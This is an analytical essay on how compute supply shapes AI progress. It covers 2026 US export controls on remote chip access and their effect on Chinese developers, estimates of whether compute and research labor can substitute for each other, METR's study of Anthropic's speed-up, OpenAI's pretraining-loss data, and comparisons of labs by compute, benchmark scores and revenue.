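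### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 15, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using chips remotely (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, so developers had four days to react.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule's main changes. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips for data centers that give "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Suppliers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

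The rule also affects chips designed by Chinese companies, because the foreign factories that make them now have fewer ways to show that the chips are exempt from the controls. Radar Digital reports that TSMC and Samsung, which make chips for other companies, have suspended some supplies to China.

BIS could still grant licenses, and at least one gap remains in the controls. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

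The effects in Asia were quick. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, reportedly canceled a $150 million contract for Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, $150 million would have rented about 2,400 chips for a year. The contract probably covered more, because long contracts tend to be cheaper per hour.

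Some of this capacity may go to Moonshot's American competitors. Asian data center operators have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) and a related article. The price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November. A loss of Chinese demand could explain the drop, but prices can move this much in a month for other reasons.

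### Moonshot's forecast

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The Business Times carried the Reuters report on November 26.

This is rare direct testimony about how compute supply affects a developer's pace. Most other evidence comes from comparing companies that differ in many ways, such as Meta and Anthropic. Here, people with inside knowledge described what one company expected to happen if it lost chips but presumably kept the same researchers and methods.

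It is still a forecast, and it is hard to tell how strong an effect it implies because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its compute is overseas. If the share is half, then losing half of the compute would halve the pace of releases. If it is 80%, Moonshot would keep only a fifth of its compute but still release models half as often as before, so pace would depend much less on compute.

Release dates are also an imperfect measure of research. According to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, was going to be much larger than Kimi K3, and in July the company was already looking for more Blackwell chips. With fewer chips, Moonshot could release the same model later or a smaller one on time. A longer gap between releases might also come mostly from a slower final training run, with less effect on experiments.

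The sources were anonymous, so it is impossible to know their motives. Moonshot could use the forecast to argue for a license, ask Beijing for help or prepare people for a late release. American officials can cite it as a sign that the rule works. But *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot was considering a $5 billion stock market listing in September. Investors wouldn't like to hear that its releases could slow down, which makes the forecast somewhat more believable. The forecast is good evidence that Moonshot needs overseas chips to keep up its pace, but weak evidence for the exact length of the delay.

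Z.ai faces a similar problem. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, and then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One source told Reuters that the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The source blamed the earlier delay partly on American companies getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The rule had been in force for only a week and isn't the main explanation for that earlier delay.

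### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Some people think export controls have helped Chinese developers by forcing them to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example. Because its H800 chips exchange data slowly, DeepSeek wrote software that sends data between them while they calculate, so they spend little time waiting. More recently, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

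DeepSeek's engineers were already thrifty, though scarcity may well have encouraged this work. They designed their A100 cluster to save money in 2021, when they could still buy standard Nvidia servers, and had to work around slow communication there too. The biggest reduction in computing for V3 came from its mixture-of-experts design, which wasn't a response to the controls either. An and colleagues trace the shift toward such models to GPT-4, whose developer, OpenAI, had far more chips.

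Liang said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" for DeepSeek, not money, and he didn't think of the shortage as an advantage. In 2023 he explained that research needs more compute than copying a model, because copying takes only a few training runs while research takes many experiments and comparisons. DeepSeek has since raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, in its first outside financing, according to a Tencent Tech report summarized in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026). DeepSeek can use that money to buy more compute only if suppliers are able to sell it.

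The best Chinese models have nevertheless stayed fairly close to the American ones. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months earlier. In early 2025, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1 on several tests, within about four months of o1's release. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Kimi K3 was approaching the leading American systems in July 2026, despite Moonshot's limited compute. By late November the outlook was worse, and Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

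These estimates use different tests and models, so they can't show a precise trend. But a lag of four to nine months is small for companies with much less compute. Two possible reasons are that these companies use compute more efficiently and that followers can skip many experiments.

Distillation further reduces the compute a developer needs to follow American labs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, and Moonshot has faced similar accusations over Kimi K3. A developer that does this benefits from experiments and training runs that someone else did on American chips, so its own chip-hours understate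 the compute behind its model, and some of its apparent efficiency comes from copying.

Z.ai's delay suggests that distillation was important, since better safeguards against it were enough to hold up a major model. But American companies strengthened those safeguards in the same year that Washington restricted overseas computing power. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to having fewer chips and how much to the safeguards.

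## How available compute changes the speed and size of experiments

Researchers can use extra chips to run more experiments, run larger ones or get results sooner. An H100 doing real training work performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a fifth of its 8-bit peak. A developer with 100,000 of them for research therefore has

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

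A developer whose chips can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day could run about 35 experiments of 10²³ operations every day, or use all its chips to complete one run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If it gave the large run only 30% of the chips, that run would take 96 days, and researchers could use the rest for about 24 of the smaller experiments a day.

The general rule is

number of experiments × size of each = chips × speed per chip × time.

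Tripling the chips triples the right-hand side, and the developer has to decide how to spend the increase:

| Fleet and plan | Experiments | Operations in each | Time to finish all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 1,000 | 10²³ | 29 days |
| 300,000 chips, more experiments | 3,000 | 10²³ | 29 days |
| 300,000 chips, larger experiments | 1,000 | 3 × 10²³ | 29 days |
| 300,000 chips, shorter wait | 1,000 | 10²³ | 10 days |
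| 300,000 chips, some of each | 1,440 | 1.44 × 10²³ | 20 days |

A developer would need 27 times as many chips to run three times as many experiments, each three times as large, in a third of the time.

OpenAI's research compute more than tripled in 2025, from about 275,000 to 900,000 H100e. At the speed assumed here, that raised the number of 10²³-operation experiments it could run each day from about 95 to about 310. If its frontier models had also tripled in size, and it tested ideas at a fixed fraction of that size, it could have run only slightly more experiments than before.

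A larger fleet shortens the wait for a particular result only if the developer uses more chips for that experiment. An experiment of 10²³ operations takes 2.9 days on 1,000 chips. A fleet of 100,000 chips can run a hundred such experiments at once, and a fleet of 300,000 can run three hundred, but each still takes 2.9 days. To get a result in one day, the developer has to put 3,000 chips on each experiment.

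Short waits matter most when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose a project has ten rounds of experiments and researchers need two days after each round to study the results and prepare the next. The project takes 49 days with 1,000 chips per experiment and 30 days with 3,000, so tripling the chips makes the project only about 1.6 times as fast.

### Why small experiments can mislead

Making experiments smaller is the cheapest way to run more of them. A hundred experiments of 10²¹ operations use the same total computing power as one of 10²³. But some methods help large models much more than small ones, so a small test can lead researchers to reject a good idea.

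In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. He supposes that the mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. To measure the gain at either size, researchers have to train one model with the design and one without it. With 100,000 H100s all in use, the two small runs would take five seconds and the two large ones almost six days.

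Developers usually compromise by testing at several sizes and extrapolating. Runs of 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations together use 11% more computation than the largest alone. If the gain in Davidson's example rose steadily with size, researchers would measure efficiency gains of about 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.4 times in these tests and notice the trend. However, a trend can change beyond the largest test, and a developer with more chips can test at larger sizes before starting a final run.

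The effect seems to occur in practice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better pretraining algorithms improve efficiency 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier.

This also makes it hard for outsiders to learn what drives progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs and public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on them and gave the models ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the number in a 10²⁶-operation run. If new designs help mainly at large scale, the experiment understates their value to a frontier developer.

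Davidson is mainly interested in what would happen if AI took over AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Developers then couldn't count on larger training runs to make their new methods more useful, but he thinks this would slow progress only a little. In another invented example, a year's new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient when training compute also triples, and 2.5 times as efficient when it doesn't grow.

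### Runs that extra chips can't shorten

Training adjusts a model in steps, and each step starts from the model that the last one produced. Extra chips can share the work within a step, but they have to exchange their results before the next one. High-Flyer's engineers had this problem when 640 of their GPUs were only 12 times as fast as 40, instead of 16 times. A developer can also give the model more text in each step and take fewer steps, but beyond some point more text does little to improve each adjustment.

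Reinforcement learning can have a stricter limit, because the model has to finish a practice task before anyone can score it. The model writes its answer one piece at a time, so extra chips don't speed up a single answer much. If each task takes an hour and the run needs 1,000 consecutive steps, it will take about six weeks no matter how many chips it uses. More chips would let the model practice on more tasks in each step. Developers can also start the next step before the slowest tasks finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

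Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) noted that longer tasks could make training runs longer, though it did not expect this to happen soon. It also explained that developers like to keep runs short because a better method that researchers discover during a run usually has to wait for the next one. This makes the length of a run a bigger drawback when algorithms are improving quickly.

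A developer with many chips can therefore still be slow to release a model if the model's practice tasks take a long time. The developer can run other experiments while it waits, which makes its next model better but doesn't get the current one released sooner.

### The cost of new chips

New types of chip perform poorly until engineers adapt their software to them, so an H100e of new chips is at first less useful than the arithmetic so far assumes. If a new type averages half its eventual speed for the first six months, the developer loses the equivalent of three months of full-speed output, or a quarter of the first year's. Delays such as those caused by overheating GB200 racks in early 2025 add to this loss.

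Anthropic has more experience than most developers with using several types of chips. "It took us years to do this," its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in an interview summarized in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Anthropic wrote its own compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a chip. This lets it move chips between research and customers and buy from whichever supplier has capacity. A developer that first tries to use several types during a shortage would get much less out of the new chips, at least for some months.

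The work also takes time from engineers who could otherwise be improving models. It is more worthwhile for a large fleet, because writing the software costs about the same for 10,000 chips as for a million.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A developer that is short of chips could hire more researchers, who might design better experiments and waste fewer of them. Economists describe how well this works with a production function, a formula for how much output a company gets from its inputs. A common one for two inputs has a constant elasticity of substitution:

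F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labor, and γ sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. When σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of one input with enough of the other, but when σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits its research effort. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

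The table shows what happens if a developer adds compute without hiring anyone. Compute and labor have equal weight, and each starts at one unit.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 3 times the compute | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.9 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Close to 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |

When compute triples, the elasticity makes only a modest difference unless it is close to zero, but it makes a very large difference when compute increases a hundredfold. Because the weights are equal, the same figures apply to a developer that adds labor without buying chips.

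In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behavior of four developers. Their data run until 2024, starting in 2016 for OpenAI, 2014 for DeepMind, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

They assumed that each company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. The formula then implies

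ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute).

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, from how much compute per employee rose as compute got cheaper. It rose a lot, and their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that elasticity, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, whereas at an elasticity of zero it wouldn't change the ratio. By this measure, labor and compute are strong substitutes.

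But a researcher in 2024 needed larger experiments than one in 2016, because frontier models were larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore made another estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they measured by dividing its research compute by the training compute of its models. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero implies that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

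The estimates disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If the price of a calculation halves but frontier runs become ten times as large, an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size costs five times as much. If compute is measured in calculations, companies seem to have bought more of an input that was getting cheaper, but if it is measured in frontier experiments, they kept spending more on an input that was getting more expensive. The second pattern suggests they couldn't do without compute.

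The frontier version seems more realistic, since small tests can mislead, but it relies on much worse data. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is very different, with final runs taking only about a tenth of the total.

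An error in this ratio would be harmless only if the true ratio were constant, and it probably wasn't. The assumption also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, so the calculation mostly measures how headcount changed with prices and provides little evidence about whether companies with more experiments needed more researchers.

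The other data are rough too. The headcounts include people who don't do research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used. A company that expects a breakthrough may also hire people and rent chips at the same time, which makes the effect of prices hard to isolate. Whitfill and Wu got similar results in every variation they tried, but all of them used the same data. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

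### When compute also supplies the researchers

Whitfill and Wu assumed that people did all the research up to 2024. Since then, developers have used AI agents to write code, run experiments and analyze results. The agents run on chips, so a developer that buys more compute can now use it for research labor as well as experiments.

Extra chips are more valuable when AI can do the research. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If all the researchers are human and their number is fixed, doubling compute speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. If AI could do all the research, and the developer split its chips evenly between running experiments and running AI researchers, doubling the chips would double both inputs and therefore the pace of progress.

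Cunningham and colleagues separate three uses of compute: running experiments, running AI researchers and training models. Each could become a bottleneck. A developer that adds a thousand AI researchers but no compute for experiments may have many ideas it can't test. It also has to train better models to get better AI researchers.

Whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in compute or staff, depends on how much a better model speeds up research, how much that research improves algorithms, and how much the algorithms improve the next model. One analysis of this question uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. By its calculation, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating. Its rough estimate of the actual increase since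 the launch of coding agents is 9%, though this has been rising.

How much extra research effort improves algorithms is very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving. If a developer spends a third of its research budget on staff, which grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on compute, which grows 3.3-fold a year, its research effort has grown roughly threefold a year. These growth rates are in line with estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. If algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold a year, 1% more effort raises efficiency by about 1%. Other estimates put efficiency growth at tenfold a year, in which case 1% more effort raises efficiency by about 2%. Epoch AI warns that such estimates could change by close to a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions.

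Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers a lab where AI can do half of all research tasks and AI researchers supply as much labor as the human staff. In his model, tripling the compute for AI researchers raises the lab's total research capacity by only 58%, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. Even unlimited compute would raise capacity to no more than three times its starting level. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be more than 60 times higher.

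In the model, progress can therefore keep accelerating only if AI both quickly learns to do new tasks and gets cheaper to run. Tadepalli drew the uncertain values at random many times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. His calculation holds the number of chips fixed and leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

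A developer's number of chips isn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. Anthropic's purchases in 2026 fit this pattern. But Epoch AI notes that the leading developers may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. How fast their fleets grow would then depend more directly on how fast chip production grows.

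### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from chips?

METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

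Training compute is only part of research compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, because otherwise their extra ideas would wait to be tested. In Greenblatt's model, researchers who are twice as productive and have twice the compute make progress twice as fast. Labor accounts for 55% of that speedup and compute for 45%.

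Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), which summarizes the post, reports that applying this to METR's estimate attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI assistance, 36% to research compute, and 20% to other causes. One employee METR interviewed said researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute," no longer on code.

Tadepalli's split assumes that Anthropic could get more research compute at a steady price, which is doubtful for early 2026, when the company was short of chips for customers. If the price rises steeply as a developer buys more compute, the developer buys less, and AI assistance accounts for a larger share of the split. He calculates that the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute to bring the AI share back up to 80%.

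Anthropic's accounts suggest that its researchers got much more compute. By the earlier estimate, spending on research compute and other uses grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. In Greenblatt's model, five times the compute would by itself double the pace of progress. This overstates the effect, because Anthropic's fleet had already been growing quickly and part of that growth went into keeping progress steady as new ideas became harder to find. Compute can explain a speed-up only if research compute grew faster than before, and the public figures don't go back far enough to show whether it did.

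Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead takes the doubling as a sign that extra labor can speed up research a lot before compute becomes a bottleneck, though he thinks it may become one later. If Tadepalli is right, that conclusion is too strong, because a company that doubles its experiments along with its labor wouldn't run into a bottleneck even if the two were perfect complements.

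Both explanations could be partly wrong. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in late 2025, and it may simply have learned to do large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models, so there may be less to explain.

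### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published the best data for checking whether progress follows the growth of a developer's computing fleet. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss is better. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, researchers calculate it by taking the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next piece of text, reversing the sign, and averaging the results.

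GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next piece of text a 40% chance, and the model with a loss of about 0.76 gave it 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

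OpenAI's total computing capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. The company hasn't published its capacity for 2026, but it expected to spend three times as much on compute as in 2025. Capacity would grow roughly fourfold if each dollar bought 30% more computation, and somewhat less given the rise in rental prices. So capacity was growing at about the same rate before and after loss began to fall faster.

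Steady growth like this can't by itself explain a sudden acceleration. If quadrupling compute each year lowered loss by 0.022, and each further quadrupling had the same effect, OpenAI would have needed to multiply its compute by more than 18,000 each year to lower loss by 0.156 a year. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training grows, predict a smaller improvement from each increase, which makes compute growth an even less plausible explanation.

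A developer can add compute without making its training runs larger. For most of 2023 to 2025, OpenAI used little of its added compute for larger pretraining runs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model that many users found disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from late 2024 that companies were getting too little from bigger pretraining runs. OpenAI then put more of its compute into reinforcement learning, and GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

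*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that OpenAI could have built up several years of unused room for larger runs. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research and a much larger fleet of computers within a few months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from that time as two years of research coming together.

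By a rough calculation, delayed use of the larger fleet could account for 40% to 80% of the fall in loss between February and November 2026, which was about 0.12 at the new rate. Two years of fourfold annual growth is a 16-fold increase in compute. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published how much more compute GPT-4 took. If it took ten times as much, a 16-fold increase would lower loss by about 0.10; if it took a hundred times as much, by about 0.05. The fleet's true share is probably lower than this range suggests, because better data and methods also contributed to GPT-4's lower loss.

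The order in which the models were released may also explain part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. OpenAI had already reached that loss in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, a large model, and then released smaller ones. Some of the improvement in 2026 therefore returned OpenAI to where it had been a year earlier.

Better methods and data probably explain much of the rest. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so training on more or better code would lower the loss even if the model's other abilities improved less. Measurement problems may also contribute, because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces after GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the shape of the curve.

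AI assistance could also have contributed, but OpenAI's own forecast suggests that AI's largest effect on pretraining is still to come. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

The fall in loss also doesn't mean that OpenAI's models have been improving seven times as fast. Loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Anthropic's chief scientist makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), although he finds loss useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

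The ECI shows no matching break for OpenAI in 2026. METR hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which could explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date, but only OpenAI has the figures to draw it. If the 2026 models lay on the same line as the earlier ones, larger runs would explain the acceleration. If they lay well below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or data.

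## Comparing the cases: timing and competitive position

If buying compute early gave a lasting advantage, the developers with the most chips at the end of 2025 should have had the best models a year later. Two measures from November 2026 help check this. The first is the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had just rebuilt from nine tests, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The second comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and graded the results against the standard for an employee.

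The compute figures below are Epoch AI's middle estimates, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| Developer | How it gets compute | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Large cloud commitments ahead of revenue | 386,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 62 on the index, 65% on Epoch AI's tasks |
| Google DeepMind | A share of Google's fleet | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 62 on the index |
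| Anthropic | Smaller commitments, then rapid expansion | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 65 on the index, 82% on Epoch AI's tasks |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | A share of Meta's fleet, plus cloud contracts | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 996,000 (606,000–1.64 million) | 44 on the index |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Its own large clusters | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | Fourth among developers in September |

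SpaceXAI's place comes from a ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on September 4, before Google's recovery. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher compute estimate for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e, which doesn't change its position.

### Did compute predict standing?

If SpaceXAI was still behind Meta in November, the developer with more compute at the end of 2025 had the better model in seven of the ten possible pairs of developers and the worse model in two. The remaining pair, OpenAI and DeepMind, tied. In both exceptions, Anthropic had the better model despite having less compute. A random ordering of the five developers would match the compute ranking at least this closely 12% to 24% of the time, depending on how one counts the tie. Developers with more compute may therefore tend to have better models, but the evidence is weak.

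The match between compute and ranking was even weaker two months earlier. In the September ranking, the order was Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and Google, with the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai between SpaceXAI and Google. The developer with more compute ranked higher in only six of the ten pairs, and a random ordering would do at least that well 41% of the time. Both comparisons use the same compute figures for December 2025, and the match improved because Google released Gemini 4.

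The ranking by compute is also uncertain. If the errors in Epoch AI's ranges are independent, there is nearly a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI and about a 30% chance that Meta had more than Anthropic.

Meta is the strongest evidence against a simple link between compute and scores. It had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic by the middle estimates, but its Muse Wonder scored 21 points lower. The best score outside Anthropic and OpenAI in late October was 50, so Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, can't have scored higher than that. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, slightly more than Muse Wonder, even though export controls limit the chips Moonshot can get.

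The size of Meta's deficit depends partly on which tests are used, though. In September, on the previous version of the index, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's best model at 48, only five points behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which tied at 53.

The three developers at the top in November each had more than a million H100e a year earlier, by the middle estimates. Perhaps a leading developer needs some minimum amount of compute, and other factors determine how those that have it rank. But Meta had almost exactly a million, so the table can't show what that minimum would be.

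### How large is Anthropic's lead?

Anthropic's lead on the index is small and recent. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra raised OpenAI's best score from 57 to 62 in mid-November, leaving OpenAI three points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

On Epoch AI's work tasks, the gap was 17 points, though neither model met the full standard for an employee. A month earlier, the two companies' previous models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had both met 65% of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a big improvement on a few of them could move the average a lot. Compute at the end of 2025 can't explain why a tie in October became a clear lead in November.

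Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly matched it.

OpenAI was ahead on GDPx, a test of 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Google's best model. Safety filters block some of the biology and cybersecurity tasks, which lowers the scores of the top two models. Kan and colleagues also admitted that they were wrong to predict DeepMind's decline earlier in the year.

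Anthropic's top score was also expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 57 for roughly $0.94 per task. Prices include profit, so they don't measure compute directly, but profit margins alone are unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference. A model as economical as Sol is an advantage when chips are scarce.

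OpenAI's clearest lead is in mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index. It scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The newsletter Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first Stargate model and reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test.

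This is some evidence that OpenAI's early commitments helped, since Stargate came out of them. But a lack of chips can't easily explain why the same model was behind on software. OpenAI may have worked harder on mathematics and Anthropic on coding.

### Who was winning customers?

Competitive position looks different when measured by revenue. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was less than half of OpenAI's. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI's had reached about $50 billion (吕, 2026, *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售*), while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized.

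The two companies count revenue differently, though. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of such sales through Microsoft. Early in 2026, OpenAI estimated that its own method would reduce Anthropic's annualized revenue from $30 billion to $22 billion, according to Epoch AI. The same proportional cut would reduce Anthropic's $68 billion to about $50 billion, level with OpenAI. OpenAI had an incentive to estimate its competitor's revenue low, but even with this cut, Anthropic had caught up in nine months after starting with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute.

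Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argues that Anthropic's growth nearly stopped between July and September, even though its revenue was almost 50% higher in the third quarter than in the second.

A rough calculation supports this. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $30 billion at the end of March, or $2.5 billion a month. To bring in $11.6 billion over the second quarter with steady growth, monthly revenue would have had to reach about $5.7 billion by the end of June. With no further growth, the next three months would have brought in $17.0 billion, which is what Anthropic reported. If most of the spring growth came early in the quarter, revenue was lower at the end of June and grew somewhat over the summer.

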